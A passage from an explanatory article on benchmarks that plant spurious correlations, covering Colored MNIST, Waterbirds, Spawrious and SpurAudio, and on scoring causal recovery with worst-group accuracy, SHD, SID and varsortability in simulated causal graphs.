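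The environments in step 4 have to differ in the right way, so two random halves of one dataset will not work. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting the data by an arbitrary variable may create new spurious correlations and destroy the stable link between the causal feature and the label. Suppose the causal feature agrees with the label in 75% of examples, and those examples go in one environment and the rest in another. The causal feature then always agrees with the label in the first environment and never in the second, so it looks like the unstable feature.

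One way to break the link in step 5 is to shuffle the spurious features. In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) generate test data from the same equations as the training data, then randomly redistribute the values of the spurious features across the examples. With coloured digits, this would mean shuffling the colours among the test images. The numbers of red and green images would stay the same, but colour would no longer help to predict the label.

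Reversing the link between colour and label in the test set is a harsher test than shuffling the colours, but a model could still do well on it by relying on colour. If colour agrees with the label in only 10% of test images, a rule that always picks the opposite label to the one the colour indicates is right for the other 90%. If the colours are shuffled instead, no use of colour can raise the expected score.

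The main control in step 6 is an oracle. Aubin and colleagues obtain one by training a model on pooled data, with the spurious features randomized in both the training and test sets. Those features can't help the oracle predict the target, so its error shows how well a model can do with the causal features alone. In one of their problems, five inputs cause the target, five are effects of it, and the amount of noise differs between three environments. The average squared errors on the shuffled test data were as follows.

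| Environment | Pooled training | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.62 | 0.05 |
| Second | 14.25 | 11.27 |
| Third | 24.22 | 19.93 |

About four fifths of the pooled model's error in the third environment is noise that the causal features could not have predicted, since the oracle's error there is 19.93. In the first environment, almost all of the error comes from the model's use of the effects. Without the oracle for comparison, the pooled model would seem to fail worst in the third environment, where its error is 15 times as high as in the first.

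### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues applied the recipe to handwritten digits in Colored MNIST. They made each image as follows:

1. Give the image a preliminary label of 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip that label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
3. Copy the final label to a colour code, then flip the code with a probability of 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.
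4. Colour the image red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

An image of a 7, for example, starts with the label 1. If the flip in step 2 changes the label to 0, the image has an 80% chance of being green in the first environment, 90% in the second and 10% at test.

These flip probabilities determine the accuracy of any simple rule. A rule that uses only colour is right whenever the colour code was not flipped, and a rule that identifies every digit perfectly is right whenever the label was not flipped.

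| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Digit only | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A network can see both the digit and the colour, so the best pooled rule might combine them. If the two training environments are the same size, colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled images. The flips are independent, so 10,000 training images would divide like this:

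| | Digit matches the label | Digit does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Colour matches the label | 6,375 | 2,125 |
| Colour does not match | 1,125 | 375 |

Digit and colour indicate different labels in 3,250 images, and colour is right in 2,125 of those, or 65%. The most accurate rule therefore uses colour whenever the two conflict, so it gives the same answers as the colour-only rule. Reading the digit only affects how confident the network should be: 94% when the two agree and 65% when they conflict. Colour is also the better predictor in the first environment alone, where colour is right and the digit wrong in 20% of images, against 15% for the opposite. The digit would be the better predictor only if colour agreed with the label less than 75% of the time.

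Arjovsky and colleagues reported these accuracies in 2019, for simple fully connected networks:

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Oracle trained on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75% | 75% |

The pooled model's training accuracy is above 85%, the most any rule could reach on fresh images, so the network must have memorised some of the flipped labels. Its test accuracy is also above the 10% that a pure colour rule would get. A network would get the same test accuracy if it used the digit in about 11% of the cases where digit and colour indicate different labels, and colour in the rest.

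The oracle, which had no access to colour, still falls 2 points short of the theoretical limit at test. So a method that reached 73% would have removed the effect of colour as far as this network and dataset allow. Invariant risk minimisation, the paper's own method, came within about 6 points of 73%.

### Where the colour comes from

In the original Colored MNIST, colour is an effect of the label, because the designer sets the label first and then chooses the colour based on it. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) note in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* that many real datasets may differ, since people often label finished images. They built further versions in which the correlation between colour and label arises differently.

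In the confounded version, the random event that flips the label also influences the colour. An image is green if its label was flipped and red if it was not, but these colours are reversed in 10% of images in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% at test. If the two groups of digits are equally common, colour helps predict the label only in combination with the digit. In training, a green image of a 7 probably has the label 0, because green suggests a flip.

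In the selection version, the labels contain no noise. The designer colours each image at random, then discards images selectively until colour matches the label in 90% of one training set, 80% of the other and 10% of the test set. The digit always determines the label, so colour adds no information for a network that can read the digit.

The best pooled rules for the three versions follow from these set-ups:

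| How colour is linked to the label | Best pooled rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the label | Follow the colour | 85% | 10% |
| Confounded | Read the digit, then reverse the answer if the image is green | 85% | 10% |
| Selection | Read the digit | 100% | 100% |

Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on between 1,000 and 60,000 images in which colour was correlated with the label. Invariant risk minimisation had a lower test error than training on the pooled data when colour was an effect of the label, when a confounder affected both, and in a hybrid of the two. When the correlation came from how the images were selected, neither method was clearly better.

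On the confounded version of Colored MNIST, pooled training had a test error of 70% and invariant risk minimisation had 45%. Guessing would give 50%, and a classifier that read every digit correctly would give 25%. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that correlations from a confounder may take more data to remove. A method's success on the original Colored MNIST is therefore weak evidence that it will work on data with a hidden common cause, even when the flip rates are the same.

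However, selection can also make the best pooled rule follow colour. This would happen if the designer kept the 25% label noise and selected images by whether their colour matched the final, noisy label, because the selected images would have exactly the same distribution as the original Colored MNIST. The result of pooled training depends on whether colour contains information about the label that the digit lacks, and in the version that Ahuja and colleagues tested, colour contains no such information.

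### How conspicuous the spurious feature is

Colored MNIST controls how often colour agrees with the label, but not how easy the colour is to learn. SpuCoMNIST, from *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (Joshi, Yang and colleagues, 2023), makes the colour easier or harder to learn by varying the size of a coloured background patch. It groups the ten digits into five classes and gives each class its own colour, which appears in 99.5% of that class's training images.

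The worst group is the combination of class and colour on which the network was least accurate. Pooled training gave the following average and worst-group accuracies.

| Size of the coloured patch | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 99.5% | 0% |
| Medium | 89.9% | 66.0% |
| Small | 98.7% | 97.0% |

Colour and class were equally correlated in all three cases. With the large patch, average accuracy equalled the share of images with the typical colour, which is the score a network would get using colour alone. With the small patch, the network learned the digits. A designer who reports only the strength of the correlation therefore leaves out patch size, which can determine the result.

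Varying where the coloured pixels appeared had a similar effect. Worst-group accuracy was about 45% when their positions varied little and 86% when they varied a lot.

Joshi and colleagues also used SpuCoMNIST to study how wrong labels affect group balancing. This remedy for spurious correlations fills each training batch with equal numbers of examples from every combination of class and colour. With the large patch, balancing raised worst-group accuracy to 76.8%, but this fell to 64.2% when 0.1% of the training labels were wrong.

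A small error rate can do this much damage because the exceptions are so rare. A mislabelled image usually has the typical colour of its true class, so it looks like an exception under its wrong label. Genuine exceptions make up 0.5% of each class, so with an overall error rate of 0.1%, about one in six apparent exceptions is mislabelled. Balancing then gives these mislabelled images far more weight.

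### Birds pasted onto backgrounds

Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the same method with photographs. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Each picture combines a bird with a separate background, and in the training set 95% of the birds have a background that matches their type. A network that used only the background would be right 95% of the time on new pictures with the same mix, but it would misclassify every waterbird on land.

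The designer can paste the same bird onto either background, which allows a comparison that ordinary photographs do not. But pasting also removes other links between a bird and its surroundings, such as its reflection in the water.

Results on Waterbirds depend heavily on what the network learned beforehand. Researchers usually start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Joshi and colleagues compared this with starting from random weights:

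| Training method | Worst group, pretrained network | Worst group, random start |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 66–80% | 10–24% |
| Group balancing | 88% | 51% |

The ranges for pooled training reflect differences in training set-up, including whether the researchers randomly altered the pictures and stopped training early. These differences alone changed the pretrained network's score by 14 points, so a weak baseline can make a new method look better than it is.

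When the network was trained from random weights, its worst-group accuracy was no better than guessing between two classes, even with perfectly balanced groups. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the small number of pictures and the difficulty of telling the birds apart. The pretrained network had probably learned to recognise bird shapes before it was trained on Waterbirds. A high score may therefore mean that a method gave more weight to features the network already had, rather than helping the network learn them.

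By 2023, Waterbirds also left little room for improvement. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) cites a worst-group accuracy of 90.5% for a pretrained network trained to minimise loss on the worst group. It adds that balancing the classes alone removes most of the difficulty of Waterbirds and of a hair-colour task built on CelebA faces.

### Generated dogs

Lynch and colleagues built a harder benchmark, Spawrious, from 152,064 generated images of four dog breeds in front of six kinds of background. They filled in a template with a fur colour, breed, pose, location and time of day, then gave the resulting description to Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text into images. A second model captioned each image, and they discarded images whose captions lacked keywords such as "dog".

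In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own usual background, and all four share a second one. The hardest of its three splits uses these pairings:

| Breed | Usual training background | Shared training background | Test background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Beach | Mountain |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Beach | Snow |
| Labrador | Snow | Beach | Desert |
| Corgi | Desert | Beach | Jungle |

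Each breed's usual background appears in 97% of its pictures in one training environment and 87% in the other. The rest show a beach, which all four breeds share, so a rule that used only the background would have to guess the breed in those pictures. It would score about 98% in the first environment and 90% in the second. At test it would score 0%, because every breed appears in front of a background that was another breed's usual one in training.

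The many-to-many version links groups of breeds to groups of backgrounds. In its hard split, the training pictures show bulldogs and dachshunds only on beaches or in snow, and labradors and corgis only in deserts or mountains. Each background narrows the choice to two breeds, so a rule based on the background alone scores 50% in training, and the network must also use the dog's appearance to do better. In the test pictures, the two groups swap backgrounds.

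This version also removes two clues that Colored MNIST provides. First, every training picture follows the link between the groups, so there are no exceptions to learn from. Second, the link holds in both training environments, even though their backgrounds differ. One environment uses beaches and mountains, and the other uses snow and deserts, but a rule that assigns beaches and snow to one pair of breeds, and mountains and deserts to the other, works perfectly in both. A method that looks for rules that are stable across the two environments could therefore accept this rule.

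Lynch and colleagues tested six training methods, including pooled training, on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. On pictures with the training backgrounds, every method scored 98–99%. The accuracies on the test backgrounds in 2023 were:

| Split | Pooled training | Best of the six methods |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 77% | 90% |
| One-to-one, medium | 77% | 81% |
| One-to-one, hard | 71% | 80% |
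| Many-to-many, easy | 84% | 86% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 53% | 68% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 59% | 69% |

The mistakes indicate that the background caused at least part of the drop. In the hard one-to-one split, the network's most common error was labeling dachshunds as labradors. The test set shows dachshunds in snow, the usual background for labradors in training. But the network still scored 71% on this split with pooled training, while a rule based only on the background would score 0%, so the network was also using the dog.

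The names of the splits are only a rough guide to their difficulty. Lynch and colleagues chose the splits by how well a pooled model did on them, and they give no theoretical reason why some are harder than others. With this network, the medium many-to-many split was harder than the hard one.

With an image generator, a designer can produce any number of images of dogs in any setting without the cut edges of a composite, but the designer controls only the wording of the prompt. If Stable Diffusion tends to draw dogs in snow with thicker coats, the dog's appearance will change along with the background. Checking captions for the word "dog" would not detect this, or a dog of the wrong breed. Pretraining also raises the same doubt as with Waterbirds, because ImageNet includes many dog breeds.

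### Sounds mixed with other sounds

Sound suits this method because recordings can be added together. A designer can overlay a cough on the noise of a vacuum cleaner without cutting anything out, and the result resembles what a microphone in the room would pick up. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) uses this property to build a benchmark from five public sound collections.

They paired each type of foreground sound with four unrelated types of background and cut or extended every clip to five seconds. They then set the background 8 decibels quieter than the foreground, a typical difference in everyday noise. To do this, they multiplied the background signal by

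10^((L_fg − L_bg − 8)/20)

where L_fg and L_bg are the loudness of the foreground and background in decibels. If the two clips are equally loud, the factor is 0.40. If the background is 2 decibels louder to begin with, the factor falls to 0.32.

The mixing produced 50,116 clips. Two annotators rated them on whether the background resembled the foreground, drowned it out, was inaudible or contained other sounds, such as a siren in traffic noise. The finished dataset has 16,378 clips, about a third of the total.

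SpurAudio tests few-shot classification, in which a model must recognise new classes from a handful of labelled examples. The correlation between class and background is therefore planted in those examples. In a matched task, the clips to be classified have the same backgrounds as the labelled examples of their class. In a mismatched task, the backgrounds change and can overlap between classes, so a cough may have the background that pig sounds had in the examples.

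With five labelled examples per class, the results for three of the systems tested were:

| System | Matched backgrounds | Mismatched backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, nearest average | 71.9% | 61.2% |
| CLAP, nearest average | 95.3% | 87.0% |
| CLAP, label propagation | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Here CLAP, a large pretrained audio model, converts each clip into a list of numbers called an embedding. The nearest-average classifier averages the embeddings of each class's examples and assigns a new clip to the class with the closest average. Label propagation classifies many unlabelled clips together, using the similarities between them.

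The larger model was more accurate but still lost 8 points when the backgrounds changed, whereas changing the classifier removed most of the loss. To explain this, Abu Ayoub and colleagues propose that a new background mainly changes an embedding's length rather than its direction, so classifiers that ignore length should be more robust.

Their results only partly support this. Baseline++, a classifier that compares only directions, lost 8.7 points with CLAP, slightly more than the nearest-average classifier. Label propagation's advantage may therefore come from classifying clips together.

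The paper also reports that every method does worse with mismatched backgrounds, however many examples it has, but this holds only for five examples per class, not for one. With one example and a small network, MAML scored 52.1% on matched tasks and 53.7% on mismatched ones, a difference within the margin of error. For the nearest-average classifier on the same network, the drop in score grew from 2.3 points with one example to 10.8 with five. More examples can make the problem worse if they all share the misleading background.

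A third test used clips with no background. Accuracy on these was between the matched and mismatched results, which helps to separate two effects. Accuracy dropped from matched to clean clips because the model lost a helpful clue, and it dropped further on mismatched clips because the background was misleading. The first drop probably understates how much the background helped, because the foreground is easier to hear in a clean clip.

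### Photographs sorted by background

A designer can also plant a correlation by selecting existing pictures rather than making new ones. Joshi and colleagues did this with SpuCoAnimals, a set of ImageNet photographs in four classes: landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. They used CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, to sort the photographs by background. For each class, they then chose 10,000 training photographs with a typical background and 500 with an untypical one.

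The set is about ten times as large as Waterbirds, so a network can learn from it without pretraining. Pooled training of a ResNet-18 from a random start gave these accuracies:

| Class | Typical background | Untypical background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 78.8% (land) | 33.2% (water) |
| Waterbirds | 86.3% (water) | 12.5% (land) |
| Small dogs | 89.9% (indoors) | 8.3% (outdoors) |
| Big dogs | 78.9% (outdoors) | 10.2% (indoors) |

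These are real photographs with natural variation, so the large gaps are harder to attribute to the background alone. A small dog photographed outdoors, for example, may also be farther from the camera, or running. CLIP will also have put some pictures in the wrong group. Group balancing raised worst-group accuracy to between 41% and 49%, but there is no oracle to compare against to see how much higher it could have gone, because nobody can randomise the background of an existing photograph without editing it.

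Other image collections are even less controlled. Lynch and colleagues note that WILDS, NICO and MetaShift contain pictures taken under different conditions but do not plant an explicit correlation between the conditions and the labels. In one WILDS task, the test satellite images were taken several years after the training images. Many things can change in that time, so a fall in accuracy does not show which feature the network relied on.

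Control also has a drawback, because a remedy can succeed by exploiting the simplicity of a planted dataset. One method, Just Train Twice, trains an ordinary model, then trains a second one on data in which the first model's mistakes appear more often. On SpuCoMNIST with the large patch, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.4%, almost the same as group balancing, without labels showing which images were exceptions to the planted correlation. On SpuCoAnimals it reached 11.8%, barely above the 9.5% of pooled training. When a bright patch of colour is the only obstacle, nearly all the first model's mistakes are exceptions. In real photographs, a model makes mistakes for many other reasons, and the method cannot separate those mistakes from the exceptions.

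## How causal recovery is scored

A benchmark that plants a spurious correlation needs a score that shows whether a model relied on it. The simplest scores use the model's predictions. Others compare its weights, causal graph or effect estimates with the true ones. These scores require knowing the truth, usually because the benchmark's designers wrote the equations that generated the data.

### Accuracy once the correlation breaks

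Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, and the background matches the animal in 95% of the training pictures. Its accuracy on a test set depends on m, the share of test pictures in which the background matches:

accuracy = m × (accuracy on matched pictures) + (1 − m) × (accuracy on mismatched pictures)

For a classifier that uses only the background, accuracy always equals m. The table compares it with three other invented classifiers.

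| Classifier | Usual test (95% matched) | Balanced test (50% matched) | Mismatched pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Animal only | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Mixture of the two | 96% | 79% | 60% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The usual test ranks the mixture first, although it misclassifies 40% of the mismatched pictures. On the balanced test, the animal-only classifier comes first.

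Researchers often report the gap between normal accuracy and accuracy on the shifted data. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, express it as a share of normal accuracy:

relative drop = (normal accuracy − shifted accuracy) / normal accuracy

On the balanced test, the relative drop is 47% for the background-only classifier and 18% for the mixture. It is zero for both the animal-only classifier and the coin flip, so a small drop means little unless accuracy is also high.

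Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where it does worst. It can reveal a failure that would be hidden by an average over all the pictures with mismatched animals and backgrounds. If a model correctly labels 90% of cows on sand but only 30% of camels on grass, its average accuracy across those two groups is 60% and its worst-group accuracy is 30%.

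Small test groups make worst-group accuracy noisy and, on average, too low. With 50 test pictures in a group and a true accuracy of 80%, chance typically moves the measured accuracy by about 6 points. If four such groups all have a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest of the four measurements averages about 74%.

The score also covers only labelled spurious features. A network that ignores the background but relies on the type of camera could have a high worst-group accuracy on groups defined by background. A low score may be due to reliance on the background, or camels on grass may be harder to recognise even for a network that ignores it. Comparing the score with an oracle's helps to separate the two explanations.

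Sreekumar and Boddeti show that the size of the drop depends on the task, the network and the correlation. In their simulations, a variable A influences a variable B, and both influence the inputs a network uses to predict A. In the interventional data, they set B independently of A, so information about B no longer helps predict A. When the true boundary for A was complicated but could separate the classes perfectly, larger networks had smaller drops. When the classes overlapped, so that no boundary on the causal features could separate them perfectly, larger networks had bigger drops, especially if the training data contained few interventional examples.

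Sreekumar and Boddeti also measured the statistical dependence between the features a network had learned for A and those it had learned for B, then divided it by the average dependence after shuffling one set. On interventional data, a ratio near 1 means that the two sets are about as independent as shuffled ones. When the researchers varied the task's difficulty, every drop in accuracy came with strong dependence. In easy tasks, strong dependence also appeared without a drop in accuracy, so a network's internal features can contain spurious information that does not affect its answers.

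### When the shifted test still rewards the shortcut

A shifted test set can penalise shortcuts too weakly to be a useful test. In 2025, Salaudeen and colleagues argued in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks have this flaw. Models with higher accuracy on normal data often have higher accuracy on shifted data too, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. They argued that this pattern should not be strong if the shift really penalised reliance on a spurious feature.

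A simple calculation illustrates the argument. Suppose the animal's shape gives the right answer in 85% of pictures, and the background does so in 95% of normal pictures and a proportion q of shifted ones. A network that follows the background in a randomly chosen fraction f of pictures, and the shape in the rest, has these accuracies in percentage points:

normal accuracy = 85 + 10 × f

shifted accuracy = 85 + (100q − 85) × f

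| Share of pictures where the network follows the background | Normal accuracy | Shifted accuracy, q = 90% | Shifted accuracy, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Half | 90% | 87.5% | 47.5% |
| All | 95% | 90% | 10% |

With q at 90%, the background-only network loses 5 points under the shift but still has the best shifted score, so a researcher using this benchmark to choose a method would pick the one that depends most on the background. The ranking reverses only when q falls below 85%, where the background becomes less predictive than the shape.

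Whether a rising line indicates a bad benchmark depends on which models the researcher compares. Suppose every network follows the background in half of the pictures, but some recognise shapes better than others. Both accuracies then rise as shape recognition improves, even if q is 10%. A fairer comparison would use models that recognise shapes about equally well but differ in how much they use the background.

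Averaging over a whole test set can also make normal and shifted accuracy appear to rise together. In the 2025 paper *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen and colleagues searched the shifted test sets of widely used benchmarks for subsets in which models with higher normal accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. Some of the subsets they found contained more than half of the shifted examples. A benchmark that looks misspecified as a whole may therefore contain a useful test.

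### Errors in the weights

When the designer knows the equations, a linear model's weights can be compared with the true ones directly. In the example from Arjovsky and colleagues, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, the causal rule has a weight of 1 on X₁ and 0 on X₂. If a model has weights w₁ and w₂, its errors are:

causal error = (w₁ − 1)²

non-causal error = w₂²

With more inputs, the scorer averages each error over the inputs of that kind. Arjovsky and colleagues reported both for their own linear experiments.

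| Rule | Causal error | Non-causal error |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 0 | 0 |
| 0.09 × X₁ + 0.91 × X₂ | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Always predict 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both errors are reported because a rule that ignores its inputs, like the one in the bottom row, has no spurious weight even though it has learned nothing about the cause.

These errors depend on the units of measurement. Recording X₂ in centimetres instead of metres makes its values 100 times larger and shrinks its weight from 0.91 to 0.0091. The non-causal error then falls from 0.83 to less than 0.0001, even though the predictions don't change. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its input removes this dependence on units, since the result for X₂ is 4.2 in either case.

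A network with several layers has no single weight for each input, and many different sets of weights can produce the same predictions. To score such a network, a tester can change the spurious input while holding the others fixed, and measure how far the prediction moves.

### Comparing causal graphs

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer a causal graph from data. Their output is usually a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. The most familiar scores count arrows:

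precision = correct arrows / all arrows in the estimated graph

recall = correct arrows / all arrows in the true graph

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts the pairs of variables whose connection differs between the learned graph and the true graph. Each missing, extra or reversed arrow adds 1.

SHD treats all these mistakes alike, though some distort predictions about interventions far more than others. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, proposed counting the wrong predictions instead. SID is the number of ordered pairs (i, j) for which the estimated graph can lead to a wrong distribution of j after an intervention on i.

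SID computes the effect of X on Y by adjustment, as in the hospital example. It adjusts for the parents of X, which are the variables with arrows pointing into X in the estimated graph. If Y is one of those parents, SID treats X as having no effect on Y.

In a version of the hospital example where the drug (X) does nothing, severity (Z) still influences both treatment and recovery (Y), so the true graph is Z→X and Z→Y. Each of the following estimates contains one mistake:

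| Mistake | Precision | Recall | SHD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding X→Y | 67% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Omitting Z→X | 100% | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing Z→X | 50% | 50% | 1 | 3 |

Suppose that, as before, 80 of 100 severely ill patients and 20 of 100 mildly ill patients take the drug, but that 40% of the severely ill and 80% of the mildly ill recover whether or not they take it. An analyst whose graph has the extra arrow X→Y would still adjust for severity. The adjusted recovery rate is 60% for both treated and untreated patients, so the analyst would correctly conclude that the drug has no effect.

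An analyst whose graph lacks Z→X would not adjust for severity, and would make the two errors that SID counts. First, the drug would seem to lower the recovery rate by 24 percentage points, because 48% of treated patients recover, compared with 72% of untreated ones. Second, because 80% of treated patients are severely ill, the analyst would wrongly conclude that giving everybody the drug would make 80% of them severely ill.

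Reversing the arrow causes the same two errors and a third. The drug is now a parent of severity, so the method assumes that changing severity would not affect who takes the drug.

SID does not count the effect of severity (Z) on treatment (X) as wrong when the arrow between them is missing. It uses the graph only to choose which variables to adjust for, and Z has no parents in either graph, so the effect estimated from the data is the same. An analyst who took the missing arrow to mean that severity has no influence on treatment would be wrong, but SID would not record the mistake.

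For the same reason, extra arrows alone do not raise SID. Peters and Bühlmann prove that SID is zero whenever the estimated graph contains every true arrow, however many false ones it adds. If ten variables have no causal links, a graph that connects every pair has an SHD of 45 and an SID of 0. Peters and Bühlmann argue that the extra arrows cause only statistical problems, which shrink as the sample grows. They suggest that users who want to penalise extra arrows also report the difference in the number of arrows between the two graphs.

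The choice of score can change which algorithm ranks best. Peters and Bühlmann compared four algorithms on simulated data with 40 variables and 100 examples. PC, which infers arrows from tests of statistical independence, had the best structural Hamming distance (SHD) but the worst structural intervention distance (SID), even under the most favourable reading of its output. With five variables and 100 examples, a random graph had a better SID than PC in 77 of 100 runs under the least favourable reading of PC's output, but a better SHD in only 8. Peters and Bühlmann take this as evidence that PC finds connections more reliably than it finds their directions.

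PC often leaves some connections without a direction, so its score depends on whether they are read favourably or unfavourably. Reversing Z→X in the example gives X→Z→Y, which implies the same statistical independences as the true graph. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class, and independence tests cannot distinguish them. Peters and Bühlmann therefore report the lowest and highest SID within the class. The range is 0 to 3 in the example and 0 to 90 for a chain of ten variables, which is the full range of the score for that many variables.

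SID also ignores the size of an error, so an effect that is wrong by a thousandth of a point counts as much as one wrong by 24 points. It also works poorly for comparing several estimates, because the SID from one graph to another can differ from the SID in the opposite direction. Averaging the two does not produce a proper distance either. *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) shows that two graphs can then be farther apart than the sum of their distances to a third.

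### Simulated graphs that reveal their own order

Researchers seldom know the true causal graph of a real system, so they mostly test discovery algorithms on simulated data. They draw a random graph, give each arrow a random weight, add noise to every variable and check how well the algorithm recovers the graph. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that the variances alone often reveal the causal order in data simulated this way.

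A chain of three variables shows why. All the noise has a variance of 1:

- A := noise
- B := A + noise
- C := B + noise

Each variable's variance is that of its cause plus that of its own noise, so the variances are 1, 2 and 3. Sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order without any causal reasoning.

Standardising the data removes this clue by rescaling every variable to a variance of 1, but it leaves the correlations unchanged, at 0.71 between A and B and 0.82 between B and C. The correlation rises along the chain because noise makes up half of B's variance and only a third of C's. If the chain had run from C to A with the same weights and noise, the correlations would have risen towards A.

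Reisach and colleagues tested both clues on simulated chains, where the task was to decide which end was the start. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Chain length | Size of weights | By variance, raw data | By variance, standardised data | By correlation, standardised data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 2 | 97.5% | 50.1% | 73.0% |
| 3 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 65.7% | 50.3% | 55.9% |
| 10 | 0.5 to 2 | 99.4% | 50.0% | 97.0% |
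| 10 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 62.6% | 51.2% | 56.1% |

Published benchmarks commonly use weights between 0.5 and 2. With those weights and ten variables, standardising the data barely helps, because a method can infer the causal direction from the correlations almost as often as it could from the variances.

To measure how well variance indicates causal order, Reisach and colleagues defined varsortability as the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that sorting the variables by variance gives the complete causal order, and 0.5 means that it should do no better than chance. In their linear simulations, varsortability averaged above 0.94.

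Sortnregress is a deliberately simple baseline that sorts the variables by variance and predicts each one from those before it, keeping only the useful predictors as causes. On raw data with 50 variables, its SHD and SID matched those of NOTEARS and GOLEM, two well-known algorithms that use gradient-based optimisation to search for a graph. After standardisation, sortnregress did no better than it would with the variables in random order, and NOTEARS also did far worse than on raw data.

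NOTEARS depends on the scale of the data because it minimises squared error. For two variables, the total error of a graph is the variance of the assumed cause plus the unexplained variance of the assumed effect. In the chain above, A→B has an error of 1 + 1 = 2, while B→A has an error of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the true direction has the lower error. Recording A in units that make its values ten times larger changes the errors to 101 for A→B and 52 for B→A, so the false direction now has the lower error even though the system is the same.

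Variance also helps reveal the causal order in non-linear simulations. Reisach and colleagues drew an arrow from every lower-variance variable to every higher-variance one, without fitting any model. On one set of sparse graphs, this gave an average SID of 7.7, compared with 27.9 for a random order. SID suits this crude baseline because it does not penalise the extra arrows.

One could reply that an algorithm should use the same clue if real data contain it. Reisach and colleagues accept this but found little sign of the clue in a standard dataset of 11 signalling proteins. Varsortability there was 0.57, no algorithm was clearly best, and an empty graph had a better SHD than most of them. But in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025), Lohse and Wahl found opposite extremes of sortability in two real time series, one of river flows and one from a laboratory device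 whose causal links the experimenter controls. The clue could therefore help, mislead or be absent, and a benchmark in which it nearly always helps will overstate how well an algorithm works elsewhere.

### Repairing the simulations

Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, standardise each variable during the simulation, before it influences the next one. In the chain, the simulator would compute B, rescale it to a variance of 1, and only then use it to produce C. Every effect then receives an input of the same size. Extending the chain to ten variables, with all weights equal to 1, shows the difference:

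| Position in the chain | Raw variance | Noise share, standardised afterwards | Noise share, standardised during simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 50% |

With ordinary standardisation, noise almost disappears far down the chain, and each variable becomes nearly a copy of its cause. With standardisation during the simulation, the correlation between neighbours stays at 0.71. Ormaniec and colleagues prove a general limit for linear models of this kind. If every variable has at most m causes, no weight exceeds w in size, and the noise has variance σ², the causes explain at most this share of a variable's variance:

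1 − σ² / (m²w² + σ²)

With one cause, a maximum weight of 2 and a noise variance of 1, the limit is 80%.

They also prove that ordinary standardisation can leave many causal directions recoverable in linear models with equal noise variances whose graphs contain no loops, even when the direction of the arrows is ignored. If every weight is larger than 1 in size, an algorithm given this fact can work out all the directions that the equivalence class leaves open, except for at most one arrow in each connected undirected part. Under their own method, with Gaussian noise, knowing the weights reveals no further directions in such graphs. They give a three-variable counterexample to show that this does not hold for every graph.

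Ormaniec and colleagues found that NOTEARS did better on data standardised during the simulation than on data standardised afterwards, even though variance gives no clue to causal order in either. They attribute at least part of the difference to noise. NOTEARS works best when all variables have similar noise, and standardising afterwards makes the noise levels very unequal, as the table shows. Some of the collapse that Reisach and colleagues observed may therefore be due to unequal noise rather than the loss of information from variance.

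The same experiments included AVICI, a neural network that predicts causal graphs after training on simulated datasets. Its F1 score was lower on the new data than on the ordinary standardised data it had trained on, which suggests that it had learned from its training simulations to use the rising correlations as a shortcut.

Other simulators address parts of the problem. *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (2024) presents a method that leaves a weaker correlation clue than two alternatives do, although the clue's strength still varies with the type of graph. *Simulation-based Benchmarking for Causal Structure Learning in Gene Perturbation Experiments* (2024) introduces a simulator of gene activity intended partly to keep varsortability low. The safest varsortability is 0.5 rather than 0, because at 0 an algorithm could recover the causal order by sorting the variables from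 highest to lowest variance.

### Errors in treatment effects

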